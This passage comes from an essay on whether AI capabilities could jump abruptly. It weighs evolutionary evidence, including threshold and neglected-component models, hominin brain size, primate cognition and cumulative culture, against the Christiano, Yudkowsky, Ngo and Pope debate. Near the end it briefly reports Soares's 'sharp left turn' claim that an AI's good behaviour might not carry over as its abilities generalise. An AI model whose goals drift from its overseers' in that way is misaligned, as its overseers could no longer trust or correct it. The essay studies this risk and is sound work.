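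The curve changes shape when the genetic correlation, r, changes. Part of a genetic correlation can come from chance associations between genes, which fade over the generations. Parker (1966), in *Genetic Correlation and Response to Selection in Simulated Populations*, examined whether selection itself alters the correlation. A change in the animals' circumstances could matter more, as in the earlier example of the nut-cracking apes. Suppose the genetic correlation between fitness and an ability is 0.05 for a long time and then rises to 0.8. With the same heritabilities as before, the ability would go from improving at 6 per cent of its speed under direct selection to 96 per cent, sixteen times as fast, even though the brain's design had become no easier to improve.

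### A neglected component

Suppose that ability equals the smaller of two components, *a* and *b*. For an ape, *a* might be general problem-solving and *b* the capacity to learn from others. Both start at 1, and each step doubles one of them. One process doubles *a* for ten steps and then *b* for ten steps. The other alternates between them.

| Step | Ability if a comes first, then b | Ability if they alternate |
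|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 |
| 12 | 4 | 64 |
| 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Under the process that neglects b, ability stays at 1 for ten steps and then rises to 1,024 over the next ten. The alternating process doubles ability every two steps and also reaches 1,024 at step twenty. This is Christiano's case. The alternating process is smoother and reaches every intermediate level earlier, but its average speed over the twenty steps is no greater. It is slower during the second half, because the process that neglected b then doubles ability at every step.

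The fast growth lasts only until b catches up with a. After that, ability can grow no faster than one doubling every two steps. If the human jump was of this kind, we can infer from its speed how large a backlog our ancestors had built up, but little about how fast ability grows once the components are in balance. Developers can build up a backlog too, if compute (a) keeps growing while they overlook an important idea (b), as Ngo feared in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

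The flat stretch depends on the strong assumption that no amount of a can make up for a lack of b. If ability were a times b, it would double at every step in either order, and neglecting b would not change the curve. Christiano's explanation of the human jump therefore works only if the neglected skills were a bottleneck. Cultural learning might have been one, since an animal that can't learn from others has to rediscover everything itself, however clever it is.

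Alternating is also difficult, because doubling either a or b alone from the starting point leaves ability at 1. A process that kept only changes with an immediate effect on ability would keep neither change. To get the smooth curve, a breeder or developer has to reward progress on each component separately, much as Shah's monkey breeder had to reward early signs of culture.

### A threshold

In Yudkowsky's case the difficulty lies in the space of possible designs. Suppose ability is 1 while some feature of the brain, a, is below 100, and 1,000 once a reaches 100. A process aimed directly at a raises it by 5 per step, so ability jumps at step 20. An indirect process at 36 per cent of that speed raises a by 1.8 per step, so ability jumps at step 56. Direct optimisation makes the jump happen earlier but does not smooth it. If we plot ability against a rather than the number of steps, the two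 curves are identical.

A small addition to this model changes the size of the jump. Suppose other skills double every ten steps under both processes but are useful only once a reaches 100. At step 20 the other skills have grown fourfold, so the direct process jumps from 1 to 4 and then improves gradually. At step 56 they have grown about 48-fold, so the indirect process jumps from 1 to 48. Aiming directly then makes the jump earlier and much smaller, which is close to Christiano's expectation that the first general systems will be weak.

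*The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) describes a simulation in which selection acts directly on a score and the score still rises in jumps. Each individual is a string of 30 bits, in three blocks of ten, and scores one point for each fully correct block. Of the roughly one billion possible strings, about 3 million score 1, only 3,069 score 2, and one scores 3. A population of 250 strings started with a score of 0. In each generation, strings reproduced in proportion to their scores and each bit had a 0.5 per cent chance of mutating. The best score reached 1 around generation 20, 2 around generation 60 and 3 around generation 170.

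The population kept changing during the flat periods. Bits in the unfinished blocks mutated freely because they did not affect the score, and the population drifted through strings of equal score until one happened to complete a block. That string's descendants then spread quickly. The scores alone would have shown long stagnation and sudden bursts, although the target never changed.

This disproves any general rule that a process progresses smoothly on its own target. It doesn't show how common such targets are, because the researchers chose a scoring rule with large flat regions. A rule that gave partial credit for every correct bit would probably have led to the same final string much more steadily. The dispute about thresholds is therefore partly about whether partial progress towards general ability is rewarded. *General intelligence* defends the possibility that it isn't, and that an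 AI's generality would jump sharply once the system gained some central set of cognitive abilities.

In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that many systems contain threshold functions as well as smooth ones, and that human history contained a threshold connected with communication or culture. He thought it a mistake to treat this as peculiar to human history. In his view, AI's development looks simpler only because we don't know yet how it will go, and we should guess that it will have odd thresholds of its own.

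Ngo replied with his point about people filling the gaps in AI systems' abilities, and applied it to human history. He thought culture was a sharp threshold for humans because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from, and that our ancestors would have developed more gradually if there had been one. Yudkowsky said that something like this was part of why he expected little effect on economic output before AGI, because businesses would combine mostly human work with the one thing that AI did well. These two views are compatible, because the combined output of people and AI could rise smoothly even if what AI can do by itself jumps.

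### A misleading target

Direct optimisation for an ability can also do worse than selection for something else. Suppose five designs form a row, each one small change away from the next, with abilities of 5, 4, 3, 4 and 50. A process that starts at the first design and keeps only improvements in ability will stay there, so its ability curve is flat. If grip strength rises steadily along the same row, from 1 to 5, a process that selects for grip strength will pass through all five designs and reach an ability of 50. Its ability curve dips and then rises sharply.

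Researchers who use evolution as a search method call such a target deceptive. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) illustrates the problem with a maze devised by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. If solutions are scored by how close they get to the goal, the search discards those that move away from it to get round a wall, and often ends up in a dead end. Rewarding the right intermediate positions instead would require knowing the route in advance, which is rarely possible. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley found that a search rewarding only novelty did significantly better in such mazes than a goal-directed one.

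*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less information its score gives about which way to go. Human-level generality is a very ambitious objective for a process that starts with something like a monkey or a small neural network, so its score may give little guidance.

Getting stuck need not be permanent, however. In the simulations in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, a rare mutant could eventually cross a stretch of lower fitness and reach a better design. Developers have a further advantage over natural selection, because they can keep funding an approach that currently performs worse than its rivals if they expect it to do better later.

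### Whether direct optimisation finds cliffs sooner

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects to Christiano's argument on the grounds that direct optimisation should produce *faster* change in the quantity being optimised. Gradient descent and natural selection both take small steps in whichever direction most improves their target. They are therefore more likely than a process that moves in random directions to cross a region where the target changes very steeply. If evolution found steep improvements in intelligence while optimising for something else, a process that optimises for intelligence should find them more readily.

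The claim about speed is correct for small steps of gradient descent. A step aimed at X improves Y by cos θ times as much as an equally long step aimed at Y, where θ is the angle between the directions that improve X and Y fastest. Since cos θ is never greater than 1, aiming at Y improves Y at least as fast as aiming at anything else. This calculation assumes that the process knows both directions exactly, so it doesn't cover the salmon breeder, for whom selecting for length could work better only because weight was less heritable.

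But the calculation covers only the next step, and the grip-strength example shows how the best next step can lead to no further gains. In the neglected-component model, ability grows fastest in the process that had spent ten steps on something else. Fast growth can still be smooth, so the objection is a reason to expect faster growth but a much weaker reason to expect discontinuous growth.

The essay has a further argument for cliffs. Reproduction limits how much an organism can differ from its parents, so a rapid gain in ability from such small changes suggests that ability depends steeply on design. But the human lineage had about 240,000 generations in which to change. Even a thousandfold gain, spread evenly over them, would be about 0.003 per cent per generation. To infer a cliff, we would need evidence that much of the gain came in a few generations.

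The essay accepts that on some landscapes, as Christiano describes, direct optimisation takes a gradual route and a process aimed elsewhere takes a discontinuous one. But it argues that we know too little about the landscape of intelligence to assume it is one of them, and concludes that evolution is weak evidence for discontinuous change. One reader replied that on Christiano's account, selection for intelligence began so late that earlier history is irrelevant. Change after that point could have been continuous, though fast by evolutionary standards, and would then be little evidence either way. The neglected-component model shows this pattern, doubling at every step as it rises from 1 to 1,024.

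Developers may also make larger changes than evolution could. According to the essay, people who understand what they are optimising can move from one design to a distant one without passing through those in between. This would help with a misleading target, because a large enough change skips the bad designs. It would also make a sudden gain more likely, even on a landscape where small steps would have produced a smooth curve.

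### Telling the models apart

An ideal experiment would start with many identical populations. The experimenters would select some for general ability throughout, and the others for something else first and then for general ability. They would also measure the components of ability separately.

| Model | Selected for ability throughout | Switched to ability later | What the components would reveal |
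|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated traits | Steady rise | Usually a slower rise before the switch, then a rise at the direct speed | Ability improves in step with the selected trait |
| Neglected component | Steady rise, if the experimenters reward each component | Flat, then a rapid rise that slows down later | One component is far ahead before the rise |
| Threshold | A jump | A jump, usually later | Every population jumps at the same value of one feature |
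| Misleading target | Little or no progress | Possible overtaking of the populations selected for ability throughout | Designs on the way to the best one score no better than the starting design |

Comparing populations that had the right target from the beginning would help most with the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. If their capability still jumps, a change of target can't be the reason. A jump that appears only after the target changes would favour Christiano's view, particularly if the experimenters had seen the backlog building up and used it to predict the jump.

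The human lineage is only one run of evolution, and its target probably shifted. A long flat period followed by a steep rise would fit a neglected component, a threshold, or correlated traits whose correlation increased, so we can't determine which model is right from the curve of overall ability. It would help to know whether any component of human ability was already well developed in our ancestors before the rise began. Fossils preserve very little evidence about such components, and the easiest evidence to measure is brain volume.

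## Brain size and general ability in hominins and living primates

The changing selection pressures argument assumes that human ability rose abruptly and that selection had done little to favour general ability beforehand. Researchers can check for an abrupt rise by measuring the cavity inside fossil skulls to estimate brain size. Living primates provide evidence about what selection favoured. If several lineages independently became good at many things, general ability probably helped animals survive and reproduce long before humans appeared.

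### A ramp or a staircase

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a brain volume of around 350 ml for the earliest hominins and an average of 1,499 ml for *Homo sapiens* late in the Old Stone Age, a fourfold increase over some seven million years. Little of this growth came early. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 450 ml for *Australopithecus*, an upright-walking ancestor or near relative of ours, similar to the volume in great apes. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, brain size relative to body size rises steeply only once our genus, *Homo*, appears about 2.5 million years ago.

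Palaeontologists disagree about whether the later growth was gradual or came in steps. Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, found that it was gradual. They used fossils dated to between 3.2 and 0.5 million years ago, comprising 94 specimens from 13 species according to George Washington University's *Brain size of human ancestors evolved gradually over 3 million years* (2018). They grouped the fossils into 200,000-year bins and compared six models, including a steady trend, a random walk, no change, and one plateau followed by another. The steady trend fitted best by a wide margin, and every bin's average fell within the range that model predicted.

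A group's average brain size can rise because its species evolve larger brains, or because larger-brained species appear and smaller-brained ones die out. Du compares this to a football coach, who can build a bigger team by sending the players to the gym or by signing large players and dropping small ones. *Through Time and Across Traits* recounts that Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, who proposed that species mostly stay the same between short bursts of change, thought the second process explained the growth of hominin brains. Du and colleagues found that growth within lineages contributed more, accounting for 88 per cent of the increase if they divided the fossils into few lineages and 64 per cent if they divided them into more. The rest came from the arrival of larger-brained species of *Homo* and the loss of smaller-brained hominins.

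Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached a similar result with 285 skulls and a different method. They split each fossil's date into the average date for its species and the fossil's distance from that average, to separate change within species from differences between species. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains for their body mass than earlier members, and there was no further trend between species. This growth was faster in more recent species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

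Body mass is the weak point of this analysis because 184 of the 285 skulls had no estimate of their own. The researchers drew the missing values at random from the range for each species and repeated the analysis a thousand times with different draws and family trees. They got much the same results when they filled the gaps in another way. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also supports accelerating growth in brain size relative to body size.

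Some researchers still argue that brain size grew in steps. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils and sorted it into bins of 100,000 years. Brain volume hardly changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed level until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew again until near the end of the last ice age. The boundaries between these phases are uncertain, and some neighbouring phases could overlap by several hundred thousand years. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also reports repeated periods without growth, both within regions and across the Old World.

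Some of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of fossils and bins. Du's team stopped at half a million years ago, which left out most of Gingerich's last phase of growth. Gingerich's two steps still lasted about 500,000 and 700,000 years, or 20,000 and 28,000 generations of 25 years. Neither Du's gradual trend nor Gingerich's steps show a gain within a few generations, which the argument for a cliff in *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* would need.

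### How hard selection was pushing

A gradual rise might suggest that selection pushed steadily towards larger brains for three million years. Du and colleagues doubt this, because the growth was too slow. They estimated how much brain volume would multiply over *t* generations of steady selection with the formula

(1 + eβ)^t

Here β is the strength of selection and e measures how readily the trait responds to it. They took β = 0.28, a typical value from studies of living populations, and e = 0.00006, an estimate from modern humans. Over 300,000 years, or 11,110 generations of 27 years, volume should grow by a factor of 1.2. Actual growth within lineages was slower in every interval except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. They concluded that selection favoured larger brains on average, but in episodes separated by pauses too short to show in the fossil record.

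At Du's steady rate, brain volume would triple in about 1.8 million years instead of the roughly three million seen in the fossils, which is less than twice as fast. Gingerich's figures suggest far more room for acceleration. He estimated that brain volume typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, but by only 0.00011 per generation over the long run, because most of the short-term changes cancelled out. If every generation had changed by 0.15 in the same direction, the whole increase of about 13 standard deviations would have taken about 90 generations, or little more than 2,000 years.

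The second calculation is an extreme upper limit, because real populations rarely move in one direction for that long and large brains need a lot of energy. Du's calculation assumes only an average strength of selection, and a determined breeder could select more strongly. A process that aimed consistently at brain size would therefore almost certainly have been faster than natural selection, but these figures leave the size of the advantage extremely uncertain. The figures also concern only speed. The natural curve was already fairly smooth at the resolution of the fossils, so a more direct process would have had no obvious jump in brain volume to remove.

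### Volume and ability

Brain volume is a poor measure of general ability. *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between roughly 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 ml, no larger than that of *Australopithecus*. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* nevertheless credits it with sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 ml and lived at the same time as Neanderthals. Small bodies may partly explain these small brains, but a chart of brain volume against date would place both species far below their contemporaries without showing how much less they could do.

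The mismatch is even clearer within our own species. Gingerich's series ends with a slight fall in brain volume between the last ice age and the present, the period when farming, writing and engineering appeared. Measured by such achievements, human success rose fastest after brains had stopped growing, so more volume can't have been the immediate cause.

A gradual increase in brain volume is also compatible with a sudden increase in ability. Volume could be the critical feature in the threshold model, or it could have grown alongside wiring changes that leave little trace on the inside of a skull. In the neglected-component model, larger brains could be the backlog.

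The fossils weaken the claim that a *small* change to an ape produced a human. Hominin brains grew through inherited changes over three million years, or about 120,000 generations, and they kept growing within one species after another. Comparing a living chimpanzee with a living human leaves out all the intermediate brains, which makes the change look more like a single alteration than the skulls suggest. Yudkowsky can still reply that the total change is small compared with the range of things humans can do.

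### Larger brains as a by-product

Hominin brains could have evolved to be larger even if selection never acted on them directly. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) built a mathematical model in which this happens. The model follows a population of females who, for simplicity, reproduce by cloning. Each female's genes determine how she divides her energy at each age among growing her brain, her ovarian follicles and the rest of her body. Her brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, which bring in more energy.

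In the model, the number of offspring depends only on the follicles that are nearly ready to release an egg, and the chance of surviving from one age to the next is constant. Selection therefore acts directly only on follicles. A mutation that gives a girl a larger brain can still spread if it also leads to more follicles when she is older. Presumably the larger brain has this effect because learning during childhood provides extra energy during adulthood. When González-Forero removed the genetic correlation between brain size and follicles from the equations, brain size stopped evolving.

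The correlation depends on how females live. Brains of human size evolved when females faced 60 per cent of their challenges in obtaining energy alone against the environment, 30 per cent with a partner, and 10 per cent in competition between groups. Already skilled individuals also had to keep benefiting from learning, as they might if their group had a growing store of knowledge. Under these conditions, adult brain mass increased from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg. More cooperation led to smaller brains, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills.

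This is close to the case in which an ability suddenly improves because its genetic correlation with fitness has risen. In González-Forero's model, the target of selection never changes. Brains expand because new living conditions alter how brain growth affects fertility. Christiano's argument could therefore hold even if the target of selection stays the same.

But the by-product result depends partly on how selection is defined. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) acknowledge in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that the absence of direct selection on brains follows from the model's assumptions about survival and fertility. Total selection, which includes indirect effects, usually favoured larger brains early in the simulation and became slightly negative later. Many biologists would call a larger brain an adaptation if it brought in food that led to more children. The model also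 represents skill as a single quantity that helps with obtaining energy, so it can't show whether abilities became more general.

The model's agreement with the fossils is limited evidence for it, because some parameters were chosen to produce that agreement. Of the 26 parameters, 12 came from measurements, while a computer search chose the three that set the proportions of the different challenges so that adult brain and body sizes would match those of real species. The simulated paths to those sizes are a better test, and the results are mixed. The path to *Homo sapiens* roughly follows the fossils if each step of the simulation represents 11,500 years, which is only an illustrative assumption. The path to Neanderthals reaches its final brain size much too early, and the path to *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, swings implausibly between 400 g and almost 1,000 g. González-Forero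 presents the work only as a possible explanation of why human brain size evolved.

### General ability in living primates

When psychologists give people many different tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that explains much of this shared variation. Researchers can look for something similar across species by checking whether the primate species that use tools most often also tend to invent new behaviours and learn from one another.

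*Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* describes how Simon Reader and Kevin Laland collected published reports of all three behaviours and found that they were positively correlated across primates. *Pan* (chimpanzees and bonobos), *Pongo* (orangutans) and *Cebus* (capuchin monkeys) accounted for 96 per cent of recorded tool use. These three genera remained two to five standard deviations above the primate average after a correction for how much researchers had studied each one. In 2011 Reader, Yfke Hager and Laland reported a general factor across primate species that had risen repeatedly in separate lineages.

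Capuchins, which live in Central and South America, separated from the ape lineage roughly 40 million years ago. Most of the monkeys descended from their common ancestor with apes rarely use tools, so the simplest explanation is that capuchins and apes became frequent tool users separately. The pattern extends to birds, which are much more distantly related to humans. Ravens performed much like great apes on physical and social tasks in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*.

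If general ability rose repeatedly, that would weaken the claim that human generality was an accident. Several independent increases, alongside inventiveness and social learning, would suggest that animals with broader abilities had more offspring in at least some environments. Selection would then already have been favouring generality in apes, and Christiano would need another explanation for why it suddenly increased faster in humans. Optimising directly for generality would also have less to correct, because what selection favoured would overlap with generality more than he suggests.

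But these increases stopped far short of human ability. Selection may favour broader abilities until the disadvantages of a larger brain outweigh the advantages, or until some missing component prevents further gains. The primate evidence therefore counts against the strong claim that selection did not favour generality at all, but much less against Christiano's own claim, which allows for some overlap and concerns the abilities that took humans beyond other apes.

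The evidence for a general factor also has weaknesses. A chimpanzee that invents a new way to use a stick could count as a case of both innovation and tool use, so the measures are not fully independent. A factor that separates species may not separate individuals within a species, and selection acts mostly on individuals. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles raise a related objection to studies that correlate brain size with ecology or group size. Large groups might select for large brains, but animals that evolved large brains for other reasons might also be better able to live in large groups.

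### What human children do better

Comparisons of humans with other apes point to a narrower difference. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave children, chimpanzees and orangutans tasks about the physical and social worlds. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, two-and-a-half-year-old children and chimpanzees with an average age of ten performed very similarly on the physical tasks. The children did much better than both ape species on the social ones. Herrmann's team concluded that the results did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

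If human brains contained a core of generality that worked from early childhood, we might expect the children to outperform the apes on both social and physical tasks. Their advantage in social skills fits Ngo's suggestion that apes lacked cultural abilities rather than general ones. On the physical tasks, the children didn't show the radical superiority over apes that could have changed AI Impacts' view.

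But the children had years of brain growth ahead of them, while most of the chimpanzees were much closer to maturity. A core of generality that develops late, or that needs language first, would not show up at two and a half. The social tasks also favoured the children, because the children interacted with members of their own species and the apes did not. Herrmann's result is good evidence about where human children's early advantage lies, but much weaker evidence about adults.

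Selection for social learning might nevertheless have produced general ability as a by-product. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested this by comparing Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. They used zoo animals so that both groups had similar living conditions. The Sumatran orangutans solved problems better, as we would expect if selection for learning from others had also improved the ability to learn alone. They were also more cautious and less rough when exploring, so temperament may explain part of the difference. The comparison involves only two species, so any other difference between their histories could be responsible.

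Such a by-product would reconcile Herrmann's findings with a general factor. Selection might have favoured social learning most strongly in our ancestors, and other abilities might have improved with it. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes a possible feedback in which reliance on social learning favours larger brains and a longer childhood, which in turn allow more reliance on social learning. Püschel and colleagues consider the accelerating growth in brain size that they found consistent with this kind of feedback, although the cause can't be inferred from a curve of volume against time.

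### The observer selection effect

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that human evolution is a biased sample. Only intelligent creatures can ask how intelligence evolved, so whoever asks will find that it evolved in their own lineage, however unlikely that was. Suppose a thousand planets have apes like ours. If human-level intelligence evolves easily, 500 of the planets might eventually produce scientists. If it takes a rare accident, perhaps only one will. In either case, the scientists will find that their own ancestors evolved intelligence.

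The fact that humans evolved is therefore weak evidence that natural selection tends to produce human-level intelligence. Some philosophers would give extra weight to the hypothesis that such intelligence evolves easily, because it predicts more observers, but this relies on a disputed principle about how to reason from one's own existence, which fossils can't settle. Similarly, much of the record of hominin brain growth comes from our ancestors or their close relatives, and perhaps any observer with a brain like ours would find a long rise in brain size among its ancestors.

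Other lineages are more informative than our own, because humans could have evolved and studied capuchins even if capuchins had never used tools. Suppose the chance that a second lineage becomes good at many things is 50 per cent if selection often favours generality and 1 per cent if it rarely does. Finding such a lineage would then raise the odds 50-fold that selection often favours generality. Traits that capuchins and humans inherited from a common ancestor aren't independent evidence, since they may have been part of the accident that led to us. Capuchins therefore provide some evidence about how easily a primate becomes a versatile tool user, but not about how easily a primate brain evolves.

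The same bias affects a common argument for expecting general AI soon, that engineers aiming at general intelligence should reach it much faster than natural selection, which produced it without aiming at it. Natural selection may have needed extraordinary luck, so we can't infer from the existence of humans how long an undirected search usually takes. Engineers might still be faster, since they can copy what they learn from human brains and human writing.

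## Cultural transmission as another explanation of the human jump

Engineers can learn from human writing because people have spent thousands of years passing on what they know. Some researchers think this also explains the human jump. They think individual brains improved gradually, and the abrupt change came when each generation began to learn from the last and add to its knowledge, a process they call cumulative culture. If they are right, the jump came more from the removal of a bottleneck than from a change in what natural selection favoured.

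### What an animal's death destroys

An adult chimpanzee has spent years learning where fruit ripens, which neighbours to trust and how to crack nuts. When it dies, nearly all of that knowledge disappears. Its genes carry none of the details, because learning doesn't change them.

Natural selection is an outer search process that builds the brain, which is itself a learner. Selection adjusts a species slightly once per generation, while a brain adjusts itself throughout life. By Pope's rough estimate, a brain that makes two adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches later generations, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. This treats one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, which nobody can verify. But the conclusion holds even if the estimate is far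 off. If only one ten-millionth of the learning lasted, culture would still advance about 120 times faster.

One critic objected on Twitter that evolution had found ways around the genetic bottleneck many times. Many animals do learn from one another, and researchers have identified 39 local traditions in chimpanzees alone. Pope answers that these channels are saturated, meaning that each generation passes on about as much as the one before. Suppose every young ape learns exactly ten techniques from its elders. Its troop will always be ten techniques ahead of a troop of solitary learners, but the lead won't grow. If each generation instead adds one technique to those it received, the troop will have a thousand more after a thousand generations.

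Chimpanzee culture may not be completely saturated. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes an argument by the primatologist Christophe Boesch, based on more than 30 years of field studies. He argued that chimpanzees had developed their techniques for cracking nuts, extracting honey and digging for termites in stages, adding local refinements to widely shared skills. However, nobody observed those stages, and a single chimpanzee might have invented the finished technique. If Boesch is right, our ancestors started with a little cumulative culture and the human jump was an acceleration of it.

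### How accurate copying has to be

Culture might stop growing because copying loses too much. Suppose one ape invents a technique, another learns it from her, a third learns from the second, and each learner gets it right with probability f. The expected number of apes who ever know the technique is

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

This is the same series as in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile example, with apes in place of neutrons. It gives the earlier figures of 10 learners at f = 0.90 and 20 at f = 0.95, and gives 100 at f = 0.99. Halving the error rate doubles how long the technique lasts, however small the error rate already was.

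A technique that survives longer has more time to improve. If one learner in 15 finds a refinement, a chain of 10 learners will usually end before anyone does, while a chain of 20 will usually include at least one. The real threshold is less strict, since an expert may have several pupils. With two pupils each, the number of experts grows whenever f is above 0.5.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, tested the idea with a simulation. Each group began with two of ten possible simple traits. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invented a new simple trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. Less useful traits were more likely to be lost. The researchers varied the probability of loss from 0.2 to 0.7 as a stand-in for fidelity, because traits last longer when animals copy them accurately. They didn't simulate individual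 learners.

In Lewis and Laland's model, small changes in transmission fidelity could lead to cumulative culture. Combining and modifying traits had less influence, and inventing entirely new ones appeared unimportant. This result is partly arithmetic, because a group that loses traits in more than half of its steps can't accumulate them for long. The probabilities of loss, combination, modification and invention also added up to one, so lowering the probability of loss raised the combined probability of the other three. But Lewis and Laland got broadly similar results when they varied the rates independently.

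Because the simulation assumes no major change in the brain, an abrupt rise in what a species can do is poor evidence that its members abruptly became cleverer. Laboratory experiments on living people support the link with fidelity. In the studies reviewed by *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, chains of volunteers passed on objects such as paper aeroplanes and baskets, which were more likely to improve over successive "generations" when the volunteers could use teaching or language.

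### Skills differ in how hard they are to copy

The formula treats f as a single value for each species, which Charbonneau (2019) objects to in *Understanding Cultural Fidelity*. Saying that humans copy more faithfully than chimpanzees assumes that each way of learning has one degree of fidelity, that it can be measured on a common scale, and that it stays the same whatever the learner is copying. He rejects all three assumptions and points out that researchers have ranked species by fidelity without measuring it or explaining how anyone could.

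Skills with more steps are harder to pass on intact. Suppose a learner gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and must get them all right. A three-step tool then has an f of about 0.97 and lasts for about 34 learners, while an 18-step tool has an f of about 0.83 and lasts for about six. To make the longer tool last as long as the shorter one, learners would have to get each step right about 99.8 per cent of the time. In this example, better copying smoothly raises the limit on how complex a skill can be but does not remove it.

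Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, builds a similar ceiling into a model by Joseph Henrich. In Henrich's version, every newcomer tries to copy the most skilled of N people. Newcomers typically fall short by an amount α, but their results scatter by an amount β, so a few do better than their model. The average skill changes in each generation by

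−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

With α = 5 and β = 1, a population of 50 loses about 0.5 points of skill per generation, while a population of 150 gains about 0.6. Culture can therefore begin to accumulate because a population has grown, even if nobody's brain has changed.

Mesoudi made α increase with the skill already accumulated, since more complex knowledge takes longer to learn and leaves more room for error. In his model, skill then rises to an upper limit and stops. He supports the assumption that learning gets harder with a study of Nobel prize winners and notable inventors, whose most productive age rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. The study doesn't show that anyone has reached the limit, since scientists are still making discoveries.

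### Three million years of stone tools

The cultural account predicts a long period of simple technology followed by a rise, and stone tools allow a rough test. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured how complicated tools were to make. They searched published descriptions of how hominins made their tools and counted each sequence's procedural units, which are like the steps of a recipe. According to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*, they ranked 62 sequences from 57 sites.

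To estimate how complex a tool can become without cumulative culture, they used the tools of living primates, stones that inexperienced people had chipped in experiments, and random flaking. These tools usually took between one and six steps to make.

| Period | Steps in hominin toolmaking |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

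Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges for the later periods, and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives the range for the earliest. For about 2.7 million years, hominins made few if any stone tools that clearly required cumulative culture. Tool complexity then rose well beyond the baseline. The most complex tools gained three steps during the 1.2 million years of the middle period, or one per 400,000 years. They gained eleven in the final 600,000 years, or one per 55,000, about seven times as fast.

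That is a clear acceleration, but still only one extra step every 2,000 generations or so. The Stone Age curve looks nothing like the growth of technology since farming began. If cumulative culture caused both, it must have accumulated very slowly for most of its history.

The date is also uncertain. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) compared 1,197 collections of stone tools and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about two million years ago. The best-supported dates for a shift to *faster* accumulation fell within the past million years. But he warned that this result was probably sensitive to errors in dating sites and measuring technology, and to the large number of recent sites in the sample. The last problem could affect the table too, since the highest value in a sample tends to rise with sample size.

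Some researchers have argued that cumulative culture was needed even for the Oldowan, the first widespread stone technology, which appeared about 2.6 million years ago. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* disputes this, which supports the later date. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also supports it, placing the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. Hominins of that period fixed stone points to wooden shafts, which is extremely difficult to learn just by watching. However, Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures might have come earlier and rotted away.

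We can't use the tool record to separate the effects of culture from those of biology, because in Gingerich's series brains began growing again about 700,000 years ago, close to when toolmaking accelerated. Better brains might have made culture possible, or culture might have made larger brains worth the energy they use. The past 100,000 years are better evidence for the cultural account, because people went from stone tools to nuclear reactors with much the same brains.

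### Pope on why AI training differs

In a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares guessed that some team's AI would eventually generalise far beyond its training. It would master fields such as physics and bioengineering, probably without being trained for the most skilled things it did. He called this the sharp left turn, and compared it to humans reaching the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He made a separate claim about the system's goals, expecting that its good behaviour would not carry over.

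Pope replied in 2023 that we know what caused the human jump and that AI training lacks this cause. For AI, the outer search process is the developers' search for better network designs and training settings, and the learner is the network in training. A developer who imitated evolution would train millions of small networks for a long time, delete them all, and keep only slight changes to the training code. If the networks could then pass on what they learned to their successors, capability would leap, because the developer had been discarding almost all of that learning.

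Real developers do nearly the reverse, spending most of their compute on training one large network, which they keep. OpenAI, for example, reported that it could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the compute. Pope doubts that all of the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute as the final training run, let alone billions of times more.

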